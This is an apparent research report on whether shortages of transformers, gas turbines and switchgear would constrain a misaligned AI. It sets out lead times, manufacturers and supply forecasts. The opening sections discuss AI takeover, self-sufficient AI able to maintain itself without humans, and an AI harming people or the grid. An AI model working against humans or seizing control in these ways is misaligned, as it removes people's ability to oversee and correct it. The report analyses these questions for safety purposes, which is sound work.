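# Whether shortages of heavy electrical equipment limit what a misaligned AI could do

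## The question and the equipment between a power station and a chip

Heavy electrical equipment is the machinery that generates electricity in bulk, changes its voltage and switches it on and off, such as gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. Every data centre that trains or runs AI depends on these machines or close substitutes, and a buyer who orders a large machine today may wait years for it. People who study the risks of advanced AI have asked how this dependence would affect an AI system that worked against humans. It might stop the system or only slow it. It might also deter the system, because the people under threat would be the people who build and repair its power supply.

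Interest in the question comes from debate about human extinction and from the market for the equipment. AI Impacts, a research group, objected to the idea that a powerful AI might kill everyone without warning, arguing that the AI would lose the people who keep its electricity flowing. RAND, an American policy research organisation, listed the ability to survive "without human maintainers" among four things an AI would need before it could cause human extinction, according to a summary of its study by The Sociable, a technology news site. Yury Dvorkin, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, warned that a company can build a data centre or a power plant but can't connect it to the grid without transformers and similar devices, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*.

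If shortages of this equipment firmly limit what a misaligned AI could do, people have time to notice a dangerous system and can withhold the equipment from it. But a government that relied on a loose limit would neglect other precautions without gaining that protection.

### Terms

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a harmless laboratory example, in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal. The fear is that a system able to plan, deceive and resist correction could make the same kind of error.

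Takeover means that AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse, whether or not people survive. It differs from self-sufficiency. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, coined the term "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It describes AI systems that control enough machinery to maintain and copy themselves without human labour. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. For example, depending on electricians would not by itself prevent an AI from directing their work.

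Sabotage means deliberate damage to equipment, or deliberate interruption of its service, by a person or an AI. It does not include damage or interruptions caused by storms, wear or mistakes.

### From the generator to the processor

In a gas-fired power station, a large engine called a heavy-duty gas turbine burns gas and turns a generator. Electricity leaves the generator at between 2,300 and 24,000 volts, according to *How Transmission Works* (2013), a fact sheet from PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States. If the turbine or the generator fails, the station stops producing electricity and other stations have to replace its output.

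That voltage is too low for sending power long distances. The power in a line is the voltage multiplied by the current, and the heat lost in the wires grows with the square of the current. Ten times the voltage therefore carries the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. A generator step-up transformer just outside the station raises the voltage. It has two sets of windings around a steel core. Alternating current in one set creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which induces a voltage in the other. The ratio between the numbers of turns sets the ratio between the voltages. Without this transformer, a working generator cannot deliver its power to the grid.

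Transmission lines then carry the power across country. Most grids form a mesh, so when one line goes out of service, its power shifts to others if they have room for it. The lines meet at substations, which contain transformers and equipment for switching, protection and control, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Large power transformers there bring the voltage back down. These transformers are custom-built. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Department of Energy presentation, puts the heaviest at about 400 tons and the average production run at about 1.3 units per design. When one fails, the customers it supplies lose power unless a neighbouring transformer or another line can take the load.

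Every junction on the route has switchgear, which includes circuit breakers and the related devices that connect, disconnect and protect parts of an electrical system. When a short circuit sends a surge of current through a line, a breaker opens within a fraction of a second and cuts off the faulty part before the surge can wreck the rest. A site with a good transformer but no working switchgear cannot be powered, because operators cannot safely turn the transformer on.

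A large data centre repeats much of this on a smaller scale. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a study for the power engineers' association ESIG, describes a typical arrangement. The site's own transformer reduces the incoming supply to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts, a network at that voltage distributes it through the building, and smaller transformers reduce it to about 400 volts for the servers. Losing a main transformer can threaten the whole site, while losing a small one affects only a section of it.

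An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, usually sits between those smaller transformers and the servers. It is a bank of batteries with electronics that keep the voltage steady. If the grid voltage strays outside the range that the computers tolerate, the UPS powers them until standby generators start. A failed UPS may go unnoticed until the next disturbance shuts the servers down. Meier and colleagues note that some sites that only train AI models can do without a UPS, because a training run saves its progress at intervals and can restart from the last save. Other designers move the batteries into the server racks. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that this could save about 10 per cent of the energy used in power delivery.

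Data centres do use this backup. In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in the Northern Virginia area triggered their protective systems, which took more than 3,000 megawatts of demand off the grid, the largest event of its kind so far (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*). This left the grid with surplus power, and regional voltage rose until operators restored normal conditions.

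The last conversions happen within a few metres of the chip. Power supply units in the rack turn alternating current into direct current, and regulators on the circuit board bring it down to between 0.8 and 1.2 volts, the range that *EasyRider* (2026) gives for the processor. A failure here stops a server or a rack but leaves the rest of the building running. Mughees and colleagues put the power lost at 2 to 3 per cent in distribution, 2 to 4 in the UPS, 4 to 6 in the rack supplies and 8 to 12 in the final regulators. Compounded, these losses turn 15 to 23 per cent of the power on this path into heat before it reaches a processor, and cooling uses a further share of the power the site buys.

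### How much equipment a data centre needs

Engineers size this equipment in two units. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures the rate at which electricity delivers energy. Mughees and colleagues report that one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, so a megawatt runs four or five racks. A megavolt-ampere (MVA) measures the voltage across a device multiplied by the current through it. The two can differ because voltage and current in the grid both swing back and forth many times a second, and when the swings fall out of step, part of the current delivers no energy. Megawatts equal megavolt-amperes multiplied by the power factor, which is 1 when voltage and current are in step and lower when they are not. A transformer has to carry all the current, including the part that delivers no energy, so its makers rate it in MVA.

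*Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, sets out the equipment that a site of a given size needs. Its design divides 100 MW of computing into 40 blocks of 2.5 MW, each with its own small transformer, a standby generator and four UPS modules. Cooling, losses and a margin bring the required main transformer capacity to about 150 MVA, which three 50-MVA units supply, with a fourth in reserve. A 500 MW campus has 200 blocks and needs about 750 MVA. It also has a further stage of four 250-MVA transformers where it connects to the grid, one of them in reserve.

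The largest data centres commonly have one more transformer and one more generator than they need, and many fully duplicate the UPS and the final distribution, according to *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026). Such a site therefore need not stop when one transformer fails.

Some data centres make their own electricity (on-site generation), which shortens the path and can remove the long-distance lines. These sites still need a generator or another source, switchgear, and usually transformers. Solar panels and batteries also need electronic converters to turn their direct current into the alternating current the site distributes. In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) count converters, transformers and UPS units as one class of equipment, because they all stand between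 a source of electricity and its use and draw on the same supplies of copper and steel.

### Running, adding and replacing

How a shortage affects an operator depends on whether the operator is running, expanding or repairing the installed base, meaning the equipment and computing hardware already in place and working. Running it takes fuel, staff and upkeep, but no new transformers as long as the old ones keep working. Expanding it takes new machines for every new site. Replacing what breaks also takes new machines, but nobody chooses when they are needed, and the damage done in the meantime depends on which spares are available.

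Yao and Dvorkin model demand for both additional and replacement transformers in the United States. If electricity use grows fast, they forecast a shortage of about 270,000 MVA by 2030, or about 28.5 per cent of what the country would need. Replacements make up a growing share of demand because many transformers in service are old, so a company with a new data centre and a utility with a worn-out substation will increasingly compete for the same factory output. The forecast shortage affects transformers that buyers want to install and doesn't take working ones out of service.

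Suppose two 100 MW data centres are built to the Argonne design. The first is already connected and running. The second has its buildings and chips but no main transformers, and its owner must wait four years for them, the longest wait that *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) reports for high-capacity units. Unless the owner finds another source of power, the second site does no computing during the wait. An AI system running at the first site has the same supply of electricity throughout.

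Breakdowns could still leave the first site waiting for equipment. If one transformer failed, the reserve unit would carry its share of the load. If a second failed, only two of the three units needed would remain, and the operator would have to cut the load by about a third until a replacement arrived.

### The case for a strong limit

Someone who expects heavy equipment to hold back a misaligned AI can set out the case in four premises:

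1. AI needs bulk power. Advanced models draw electricity by the megawatt, and more copies of them draw more.
2. Bulk power needs this equipment, because a generator is useless to a chip without the machines in between.
3. The equipment is slow to replace.
4. Only people can make and maintain it.

If all four hold, a misaligned AI could not outgrow the supply that people build for it or outlive them. It would harm itself by damaging the grid. The people who control the equipment would also have leverage, meaning that they could change what the AI did by withholding something it needed, and could bear the consequences of doing so.

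Premises 1 to 3 alone imply a limit on the speed of growth, and that limit would apply equally to a human buyer. Only premise 4 concerns dependence on people. It describes the present and may not hold in the future. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about when it will stop being true. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty.

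The report tests premise 3 first, in the sections on why the machines take years to arrive, on spare transformers and on how power came back after large blackouts. The section on manufacturers and their critical parts bears on premise 4, and so does the later section on how long AI systems could keep their power without people. The section on an AI's growth tests premises 1 and 2 by examining whether an AI could do more with power that already flows, or obtain power by another route. The sections on damage to the grid and on leverage draw on all four premises.

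## Why a large transformer or gas turbine takes years to arrive

Lead time, the time from order to delivery, consists of the time to design and build the machine and the wait while the factory fills earlier orders. Building time changes slowly because it depends on physical processes and trained people, while waiting time rises and falls with the market. Money or a government order can move a buyer up the queue, but neither shortens the time a transformer's insulation takes to dry.

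### Building a large power transformer

The buyer of a large transformer first specifies the voltage on each side, the capacity, limits on noise and energy loss, and the maximum weight and height that the route to the site allows. Engineers then design a core and windings to match, and calculate how hot the windings will get and how much a short circuit would deform them. The buyer then checks the drawings. This takes weeks or months, and the factory repeats most of it for nearly every order because few units share a design.

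A large transformer's core consists of thousands of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, an alloy of iron with about 3 per cent silicon. Steelmakers roll and heat the alloy in a sequence that lines up its crystals, so it magnetises easily in one direction and wastes less energy each time the current reverses. Few mills can do this. Yao and Dvorkin point out that ordinary remelting destroys the alignment, so scrap is little help. Recycled core steel also needs further processing and approval before it can go into a new core. At the transformer factory, machines cut sheets about a quarter of a millimetre thick and workers stack them with overlapping joints. A coating insulates each sheet from its neighbours, because in a solid block of steel the changing magnetic field would drive large currents that turn power into heat.

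Winding the coils takes more skill than any other step. Workers wrap paper-covered copper conductor around a cylinder and insert pressboard spacers to leave channels for oil. They do much of this by hand because designs vary so much. A large winding can take weeks, and a small flaw in the insulation can ruin the transformer in testing or years later. New winders need long training before they can work on the biggest coils, so a factory can't double its output just by hiring.

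Cranes lower the finished windings over the legs of the core. Workers close the core at the top and connect the bushings, insulated conductors that carry current through the wall of the steel tank. Most large units also have a tap changer, a switch that adjusts the output voltage by changing the number of winding turns in use. Specialist suppliers make many of these parts, and a late bushing can delay a transformer that is otherwise complete.

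Paper and pressed board absorb water from the air, which makes them worse insulators. The factory dries the whole assembly in a heated vacuum oven, often for a week or more, until water is about half a per cent of the insulation's weight. The windings shrink as they dry, so workers tighten them again before sealing the assembly in its tank. They then fill the tank with oil under vacuum, which keeps out air bubbles. The oil insulates the windings and carries away their heat. Extra staff cannot shorten the drying, and each oven holds very few large units, so a factory may need more ovens to finish more transformers.

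Engineers then test the transformer in a high-voltage hall. They measure its losses, run it until its temperature settles, and apply voltages well above normal, including short pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers take it out of the tank, repair it, and repeat the drying, filling and testing, which can add months.

Before a large transformer is shipped, a crew drains the oil and removes the bushings and coolers. The rest can still weigh hundreds of tons. It travels by ship, special rail wagon or multi-axle road trailer, and the haulier must get permits and check the bridges on the route. At the site, another crew refits the parts, refills the oil and repeats some of the tests, which takes several more weeks.

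### Gas turbines and switchgear

A heavy-duty gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to turn rows of blades on a shaft. In the most advanced machines, the gas reaching the first row is hotter than the melting point of the metal. The blades survive because cool air flows through passages inside them and a ceramic coating shields the outside. To make a blade, a foundry pours a nickel alloy into a ceramic mould around a ceramic core, then dissolves the core to leave the passages. For the hottest rows, the foundry cools the metal slowly from one end so that it sets as a single crystal or a few long ones, which resist stretching. Many castings fail inspection, and makers of aircraft engines buy similar blades from some of the same foundries.

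Other suppliers cast the heavy outer casings and forge the discs that hold the blades. The turbine maker machines these parts, builds and balances the rotor, and fits it into the casing. Assembly takes months, and the maker has to order the castings and forgings long before it begins.

High-voltage switchgear is quicker to build than a large transformer because its designs repeat more often, which lets a factory build it in series. Inside a circuit breaker, two contacts pull apart to stop the current, which continues for an instant as an electric arc across the gap. Many high-voltage breakers put out the arc with a blast of insulating gas. Makers machine the contacts precisely and assemble them with specialised insulators in very clean rooms, because a speck of metal can start a discharge. They then seal the chambers, fill them and test them in a high-voltage laboratory.

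Switchgear had an average lead time of 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. A developer usually orders transformers, switchgear and cable in parallel, so the project waits roughly as long as the slowest item takes to arrive. A buyer who finds a transformer early may gain nothing if the switchgear is late.

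### How lead times have changed

The US Department of Energy's 2012 study *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* reported average lead times for 2010 of 5 to 12 months from American factories and 6 to 16 months from foreign ones. The department warned that the wait could exceed 20 months if a key part ran short or a transformer needed a lot of new engineering. Its 2014 update repeated these ranges, which cover the whole time from order to delivery. Manufacturers could therefore design, build and ship many large transformers in about a year when their factories had room.

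By 2025 the waits had grown to more than two years. The table sets the older figures beside recent ones.

| Date | Equipment | Lead time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Large power transformers from US factories | 5 to 12 months | Department of Energy |
| 2010 | Large power transformers from foreign factories | 6 to 16 months | Department of Energy |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Power transformers, average | 128 weeks (about 29 months) | Power Magazine |
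| Second quarter of 2025 | Generator step-up transformers, average | 144 weeks (about 33 months) | Power Magazine |
| May 2026 | High-capacity transformers, longest wait | 4 years | Dunlop |

Later in 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reported more generally that waits had risen from about six months to more than two years within four years. Wood Mackenzie's numbers are averages and Dunlop's four years is the longest wait, so the table does not show that the typical wait kept growing after mid-2025. It may have, or the largest units may always have taken much longer than average.

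Higher demand explains most of the increase in delivery times. Wood Mackenzie found that American demand had risen 119 per cent since 2019 for power transformers and 274 per cent for step-up transformers. It estimated that the supply of power transformers in 2025 would fall 30 per cent short of demand. Prices also rose, by 77 per cent for power transformers and 45 per cent for step-up transformers. Since the factory steps have changed little since 2010, most of the added time is probably spent waiting, either for a place on the production line or for parts from suppliers that also have backlogs.

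Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker who owns Bolt Electrical, denies that there is a shortage. He told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer in any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings. He blames the long waits on utilities, whose lists of approved suppliers exclude manufacturers with spare capacity. Tarver earns a commission on such sales, and the magazine notes that his account is hard to check. Utilities also have reason to be selective, since a badly made transformer can fail and cut off power to thousands of customers. Still, his delivery time is believable because it falls within the range that the Department of Energy reported for foreign factories in 2010.

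If building and delivery take about 14 months, then roughly half of the 128-week average wait is spent on something else. For a four-year wait, that share is about 70 per cent.

### Working out the queue

Makers call the equipment that customers have ordered but not yet received their backlog. If a factory serves customers in order and its output stays constant, a new customer's wait follows from a simple formula, a version of what queueing theorists call Little's law:

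wait = backlog ÷ yearly output

GE Vernova, an American maker of gas turbines and grid equipment, had 116 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of gas turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Firm orders made up 53 GW. The other 63 GW was slot reservations, which are paid places in the queue that a customer may later turn into an order. The company shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year. It expected to reach an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030.

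| What counts as backlog | Yearly output | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Firm orders, 53 GW | 20 GW | 2.7 years |
| Orders and reservations, 116 GW | 20 GW | 5.8 years |
| Orders and reservations, 116 GW | 30 GW | 3.9 years |
| Orders and reservations, 116 GW | 12 GW | 9.7 years |

The answers range from under three years to almost ten, though the time needed to build a turbine is the same in each. A better estimate assumes that output grows as GE Vernova plans. If the company builds 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 22 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW in 2030, it would finish 113 GW by the end of 2030, and the last 3 GW of the queue would leave the factory in early 2031. This is consistent with the company's own schedule. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in July that the company was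 taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

The formula still leaves out some things that affect buyers. Some customers reserve late slots because their sites won't be ready sooner, which can leave earlier slots open. Turbines also come in different sizes, and an open slot for a small machine is no use to someone who needs a large one.

GE Vernova's queue for gas turbines has grown because new orders exceed output. The company reported that its turbine orders and reservations rose from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025, then to 100 GW by the end of March 2026 and 116 GW by the end of June. In the second quarter of 2026 it signed 20 GW of new contracts, almost seven times what it shipped. Its competitors also have long queues. Jaffe (2026), an energy writer for the training company EUCI, put the backlog at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines.

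GE Vernova's third-quarter results, published on 28 October, showed no sign of a collapse in demand. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, reported company-wide orders of $29.3 billion, 96 per cent more than a year earlier on a like-for-like basis, and a total backlog of $197 billion. Those totals include maintenance contracts and grid equipment, so they cannot replace the 116 GW in the formula. Turbine orders may have started to slow, since the market research firm Industrial Info Resources described them in a headline as "Strong, if Slower". Slower orders alone would not shorten the queue unless they fell below shipments.

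The October figures allow a rough estimate of the wait for grid equipment. GE Vernova's electrification business, whose products include transformers and switchgear, had an equipment backlog of $42.2 billion and quarterly revenue of $3.9 billion. At that rate the backlog would take about 2.7 years to clear, close to Wood Mackenzie's average for step-up transformers. The true wait probably differs somewhat, because the revenue includes some services and was growing at 51 per cent a year.

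### How the wait could shrink

A queue can shorten quickly if customers leave it. If half of GE Vernova's reservations lapsed, its contracts would fall to 84.5 GW and the wait at 20 GW a year would drop from 5.8 years to 4.2. Reservations are easier to give up than firm orders, and data centre developers would have reason to do so if they found cheaper power or lost their financing. Demand for turbines has fallen short before. Turbomachinery Magazine notes that the industry had more factory capacity than it could use for much of the past decade, which helps explain why turbine makers were slow to build more.

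A buyer can also move ahead of others in the queue. The US Defense Production Act allows the federal government to make companies fill certain orders before the rest. A manufacturer might also put a customer who pays more first. The favoured buyer waits little more than the time it takes to build the machine, perhaps a year for a transformer if the parts are available, but everyone who was ahead of that buyer waits longer because priority doesn't increase the number of machines built.

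More machines require more factory capacity, and makers are adding it. GE Vernova is expanding mostly inside its existing turbine plants. It had installed about 325 new machines there by mid-2026 and expected to reach about 400 by the end of the year. Strazik has said that much of the extra capacity for 30 GW a year will also fit within the present sites. Transformer makers, by contrast, are building new plants as well as enlarging old ones. According to Power Magazine, they have committed nearly $2 billion to North American transformer production since 2023, including these projects:

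- HD Hyundai Electric aimed to raise its American output by 30 per cent by 2026 by enlarging its Alabama operation.
- Siemens Energy is building its first American plant for large power transformers, in North Carolina, for $150 million. It expects production to begin in early 2027.
- Eaton is spending $340 million on a plant for three-phase transformers in South Carolina, also with a 2027 start.
- Hitachi Energy is putting $457 million into a plant in Virginia that should be the country's largest for large power transformers by 2028. It is also spending 270 million Canadian dollars to nearly triple large-transformer output at a factory in Quebec.

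Wood Mackenzie expects some of the shortages to ease as such plants open, but it expects the shortage of pad-mounted three-phase transformers, the ground-level boxes that supply large buildings, to get worse. A new plant also needs core steel, bushings and trained winders, and it may take some of these from existing plants until suppliers expand too. Deliveries can start when a plant opens, but full output usually comes later.

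This equipment is therefore slow to replace for an ordinary buyer who joins the queue in 2026. A buyer with priority would wait much less, but still months, because the equipment takes that long to build. Waits could be shorter for everybody by 2030 if orders level off and the new factories open on time.

### A forecast of shortages to 2030

Yao and Dvorkin published their forecast of American equipment shortages in *Cell Reports Sustainability* in November 2026. It covers transformers, converters, UPS units and vehicle chargers. Few manufacturers publish how much their factories can produce, so Yao and Dvorkin used the supply of raw materials as a stand-in for factory capacity.

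It begins with a stock-and-flow model, which tracks the equipment in service and how much joins or leaves it each year. For each type of equipment, the share still working at age *t* follows a Weibull curve, a standard formula for lifetimes:

share still working = exp(−(t/α)^β)

Here α sets the typical life in years, and β sets how closely the failures bunch around it. For transformers the optimistic values are 49.6 and 4.6, which put the median life at about 46 years. A pessimistic pair brings it down to about 39. A data centre's UPS has a median life of under nine years in either case. The model then adds replacements to growth:

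installations this year = new capacity needed + replacements for earlier units that fail this year

Yao and Dvorkin calculate the new capacity by multiplying planned growth in power generation by fixed ratios. Each gigawatt of new generation requires 5.67 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, thousands of MVA) of transformers, because electricity passes through several of them on its way to a customer. General electricity demand grows by 1.8 per cent a year in the baseline scenario and 2.8 per cent in the high-growth scenario. In the high-growth scenario, more of the planned data centres also open, and Americans drive 42 million electric vehicles by 2030 instead of 33 million.

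The paper then calculates the materials needed to build the equipment. Ordinary transformers take an average of 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per GVA. Transformers for data centres take less steel but 280 tons of copper per GVA, more than four times as much. For each of ten materials, the equipment built in a year can use no more than the supply available to its makers. The paper estimates that supply from international trade data and assigns 4.6 per cent of the flow into electrical machinery to the equipment it covers.

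When materials run short in the model, they go first to matching sets of equipment for the grid, power stations and customers. Whatever is left goes to grid transformers, then to power station equipment, and last to equipment for data centres and vehicle charging.

Both scenarios have enough equipment in 2025 and 2026, but shortages begin in 2027, when copper runs out. The 2030 results below assume optimistic lifetimes.

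| Scenario | Shortage of all equipment | Shortage of ordinary transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth | 120 GVA (16%) | none |
| High growth | 270 GVA (28.5%) | 107 GVA (14.5%) |
| High growth with trade disruption | 343 GVA (36%) | 185 GVA (25%) |
| High growth with closer monitoring of transformers | 194 GVA (22%) | 33 GVA (5%) |

The trade disruption is a 70 per cent cut in materials from countries classed as less predictable partners, and it mainly affects transformers. The last row assumes that utilities continuously measure the temperature and load of their transformers, which lets them safely put more power through each one and so need 10 per cent fewer. Transformer demand is 739 GVA and supply is 632 GVA, so the shortage is 107 GVA. Cutting demand by 10 per cent removes about 74 GVA, or roughly two-thirds of the shortage.

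Equipment for data centres runs short much earlier than transformers for the grid. Even with baseline growth, the country lacks about 65 per cent of the UPS capacity and half of the transformers that its data centres need in 2027. Part of this shortage comes from the priority order, which puts data centre equipment last, and Yao and Dvorkin warn against reading the results as evidence that grid transformers are easier to supply.

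The forecast is also sensitive to its assumptions. The equipment required in the baseline scenario almost doubles in a single year, from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, so delays to planned projects would probably postpone the first shortages. The forecast also assumes that the makers get 4.6 per cent of materials. With the lowest and highest shares between 2012 and 2021, 4.15 and 4.99 per cent, the high-growth shortage in 2030 ranges from 202 to 347 GVA. Giving the makers 6.75 per cent more copper reduces that shortage only from 270 to 247 GVA, because steel then becomes the limit.

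The model uses materials in place of factory capacity, which could make its forecast too low or too high. A country with plenty of copper can still lack winders, drying ovens or test halls, and the model has no limit on any of them. It also treats steel as one material, although a transformer core needs grain-oriented steel, which only one American mill makes, according to Tuddenham. These missing limits would make real shortages worse than the model predicts. Other omissions have the opposite effect. The model has no prices, so a transformer maker short of copper can't outbid other users for it as it could in reality. The model also leaves out recycling, the repair of old units, and the use of aluminium instead of copper in some windings. Its numbers are meant as indications of scale and timing under stated assumptions, not firm predictions.

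Prices could also change which buyers go without equipment. Dvorkin, quoted by Tuddenham, expects makers to serve "whoever can pay the highest premium" first, and he doubts that a small utility could compete with a large data centre company. The order in the model is nearly the reverse, with data centres served last. If he is right, a shortage would affect utilities more, and data centres less, than the study's results show.

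## Who makes the equipment and its critical parts

If makers serve the highest bidder first, as Dvorkin expects, a buyer's chances of getting equipment depend on how many makers there are and which governments can forbid them to sell. Companies on several continents build large transformers. Three companies build most of the world's large gas turbines, and a few specialized suppliers make some of the parts for both machines.

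### Import dependence and chokepoints

A country depends on imports when foreign factories supply much of what it uses. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few providers that one of them, or a few together, can cut off a buyer. A country can depend on imports without facing a chokepoint if it has many suppliers who act independently.

Foreign factories supplied about 80 per cent of the large power transformers bought in the United States in 2025, and about half of the smaller ones for local distribution, according to Wood Mackenzie estimates cited in the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). The council, a US policy group, found that most of the imports come from established partners in North America, Asia and Europe. Mexico is the largest source, with 34 per cent of import value across all sizes. If its share is the same for large units, Mexican factories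 supply about 27 per cent of the American market for them (0.80 × 0.34). Mexico could cause serious delays by refusing to sell, but it would lose the buyer of about 95 per cent of its transformer exports.

The United States can therefore run short while makers elsewhere keep building for other customers. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* describes a study by the consultancy Rystad Energy, which found that buyers were turning to Türkiye, China, South Korea and India because manufacturers there had surplus capacity. An American shortage would indicate a global chokepoint only if these manufacturers couldn't deliver either, for example because they all needed a material that one country controlled.

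The Climate Leadership Council worries about that kind of indirect exposure, and its main example is magnets. China made 94 per cent of the world's permanent magnets in 2024. When it restricted exports in 2025, shipments to the United States fell sharply and some American production lines ran short of magnets. In October 2025 China announced further controls on certain foreign products that contain rare earths processed in China, though these are now paused. The council thinks China could restrict transformer materials in the same way.

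The damage that would do depends on how well other countries could manage without Chinese supplies. In *Supply chain risks and industrial competitiveness*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, assesses this kind of dependence for solar panels, electric cars, wind turbines and heat pumps. In each supply chain, it found at least one step where production outside the largest exporter covers less than a quarter of demand. A similar but rougher assessment for transformers has to rely on trade figures and industry estimates.

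### Large power transformers

World trade in power transformers above 10 MVA was worth $13.5 billion in 2023, according to the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). China accounted for a quarter of it, and South Korea, Türkiye and Italy together accounted for another quarter. The United States buys mainly from Mexico, Europe and South Korea, while Latin America gets nearly two-thirds of its imports from China.

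The largest makers include Hitachi Energy, a Japanese-owned company based in Switzerland; Siemens Energy of Germany; GE Vernova; HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung of South Korea; and TBEA and China XD of China. Many smaller companies also export equipment, including Končar in Croatia and Astor in Türkiye.

Trade figures leave out equipment that a country builds for its own use, and this omission matters most for China. The China Machinery Industry Federation, the national industry association, estimates that China accounts for more than half of world transformer production, according to Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026). *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng, 2026) gives a higher figure, about 60 per cent of world capacity, which it attributes to the IEA. The federation's estimate is more useful because it comes directly from the body that made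 it, although that body also promotes the industry.

Neither figure is specific to large transformers. *中国变压器走俏全球* (2026), a Chinese news report from Huanqiu, cites customs data that put China's 2025 exports at 64.6 billion yuan and the average price at 205,000 yuan (about $30,000), which implies around 315,000 transformers. Very few of these can have been large, because a large power transformer costs millions of dollars. If the customs and federation figures cover the same products, China also exports only about a fifth of its output by value. China's quarter share of world trade in units above 10 MVA is therefore a better guide to its supply of large transformers to foreign buyers.

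Buyers often have fewer suppliers to choose from than there are makers. The IEA reports that in many cases only one supplier is available, and that European and American buyers now book a factory slot before they settle the details of the order. Simpler specifications would make it easier to move an order from one factory to another. In 2024 the US Department of Energy held talks with utilities and six manufacturers, including Hitachi and Eaton, about simplifying the specifications for distribution transformers. A few volunteer utilities are trying out the simplified specifications, according to Pereira, but the trial does not include large power transformers.

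New factories are also giving buyers more choice. Hitachi's $1.5 billion expansion, announced in 2024, includes sites in Germany, China, Vietnam, Australia, Brazil and the United States. Astor plans plants in Spain and the United States, and Toshiba is adding 50 per cent to its capacity in India by 2027. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecasts that nearly 200 GVA of new transformer manufacturing capacity will open in 2026, with the largest share in the United States.

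### Core steel

Far fewer companies make grain-oriented electrical steel than make transformers. The main producers outside China are Nippon Steel and JFE in Japan, POSCO in South Korea, Thyssenkrupp in Germany and France, and NLMK in Russia. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only one in the United States. American transformer makers can also import the steel or buy finished cores from abroad, so only buyers who must use American steel depend on Cleveland-Cliffs.

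China is the largest producer of transformer core steel, with about a third of world output, according to the IEA. That is hard to reconcile with the federation's claim that China builds half the world's transformers. China would have to import a lot of core steel to do so, yet Huanqiu reports that it makes the key parts itself. *Chinese Power Equipment Gains Global Traction* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, also describes a domestic supply chain that starts with silicon steel. Chinese steel output may have grown since the IEA published its figure in February 2025. Some small transformers also have cores made of amorphous alloy instead of this steel, so China's share of transformers can exceed its share of the steel.

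The IEA's test is fairly reassuring whichever share is right. If China uses about as much core steel as it makes, mills elsewhere must already meet nearly all the demand outside China, and a Chinese export ban would remove only what China sells abroad. Prices would rise and some transformers would be late, but most factories outside China would still have steel.

Core steel can become scarce even when no government restricts it. Its price doubled between 2021 and mid-2023, partly because some mills switched to making a different electrical steel for electric car motors. Core steel makes up more than a fifth of the cost of a large transformer. Fewer mills make the grades that waste the least energy than make ordinary grades. A transformer maker can often use an ordinary grade instead if the buyer accepts a heavier machine and higher losses.

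### Bushings and tap changers

The conductor in a bushing may be at several hundred thousand volts while the tank wall around it is at ground voltage, so without good insulation current would jump from one to the other. Inside most high-voltage bushings, thin layers of metal foil alternate with paper and spread the voltage evenly through the insulation. Workers wind the layers around a tube, dry them under vacuum and soak them in resin or oil, and a trapped bubble or crease can make the bushing fail.

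Hitachi Energy, Trench and the American company Hubbell make high-voltage bushings, and so do firms in Switzerland, China, Japan and India. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. GE Vernova announced in October 2026 that it was buying Trench, so rival transformer makers may soon have to buy bushings from a competitor. The purchase does not reduce the number of factories.

A tap changer makes small adjustments to the ratio between a transformer's two voltages by changing the number of turns in a winding. Adding ten turns to a winding of 1,000, for example, changes the ratio by 1 per cent. Utilities need this because the voltage on the grid drifts as demand rises and falls. An on-load tap changer makes the change without interrupting the current. It briefly connects the old and new positions through a resistor, then disconnects the old one. It may do this hundreds of thousands of times over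 its life, so its contacts and springs have to be very reliable.

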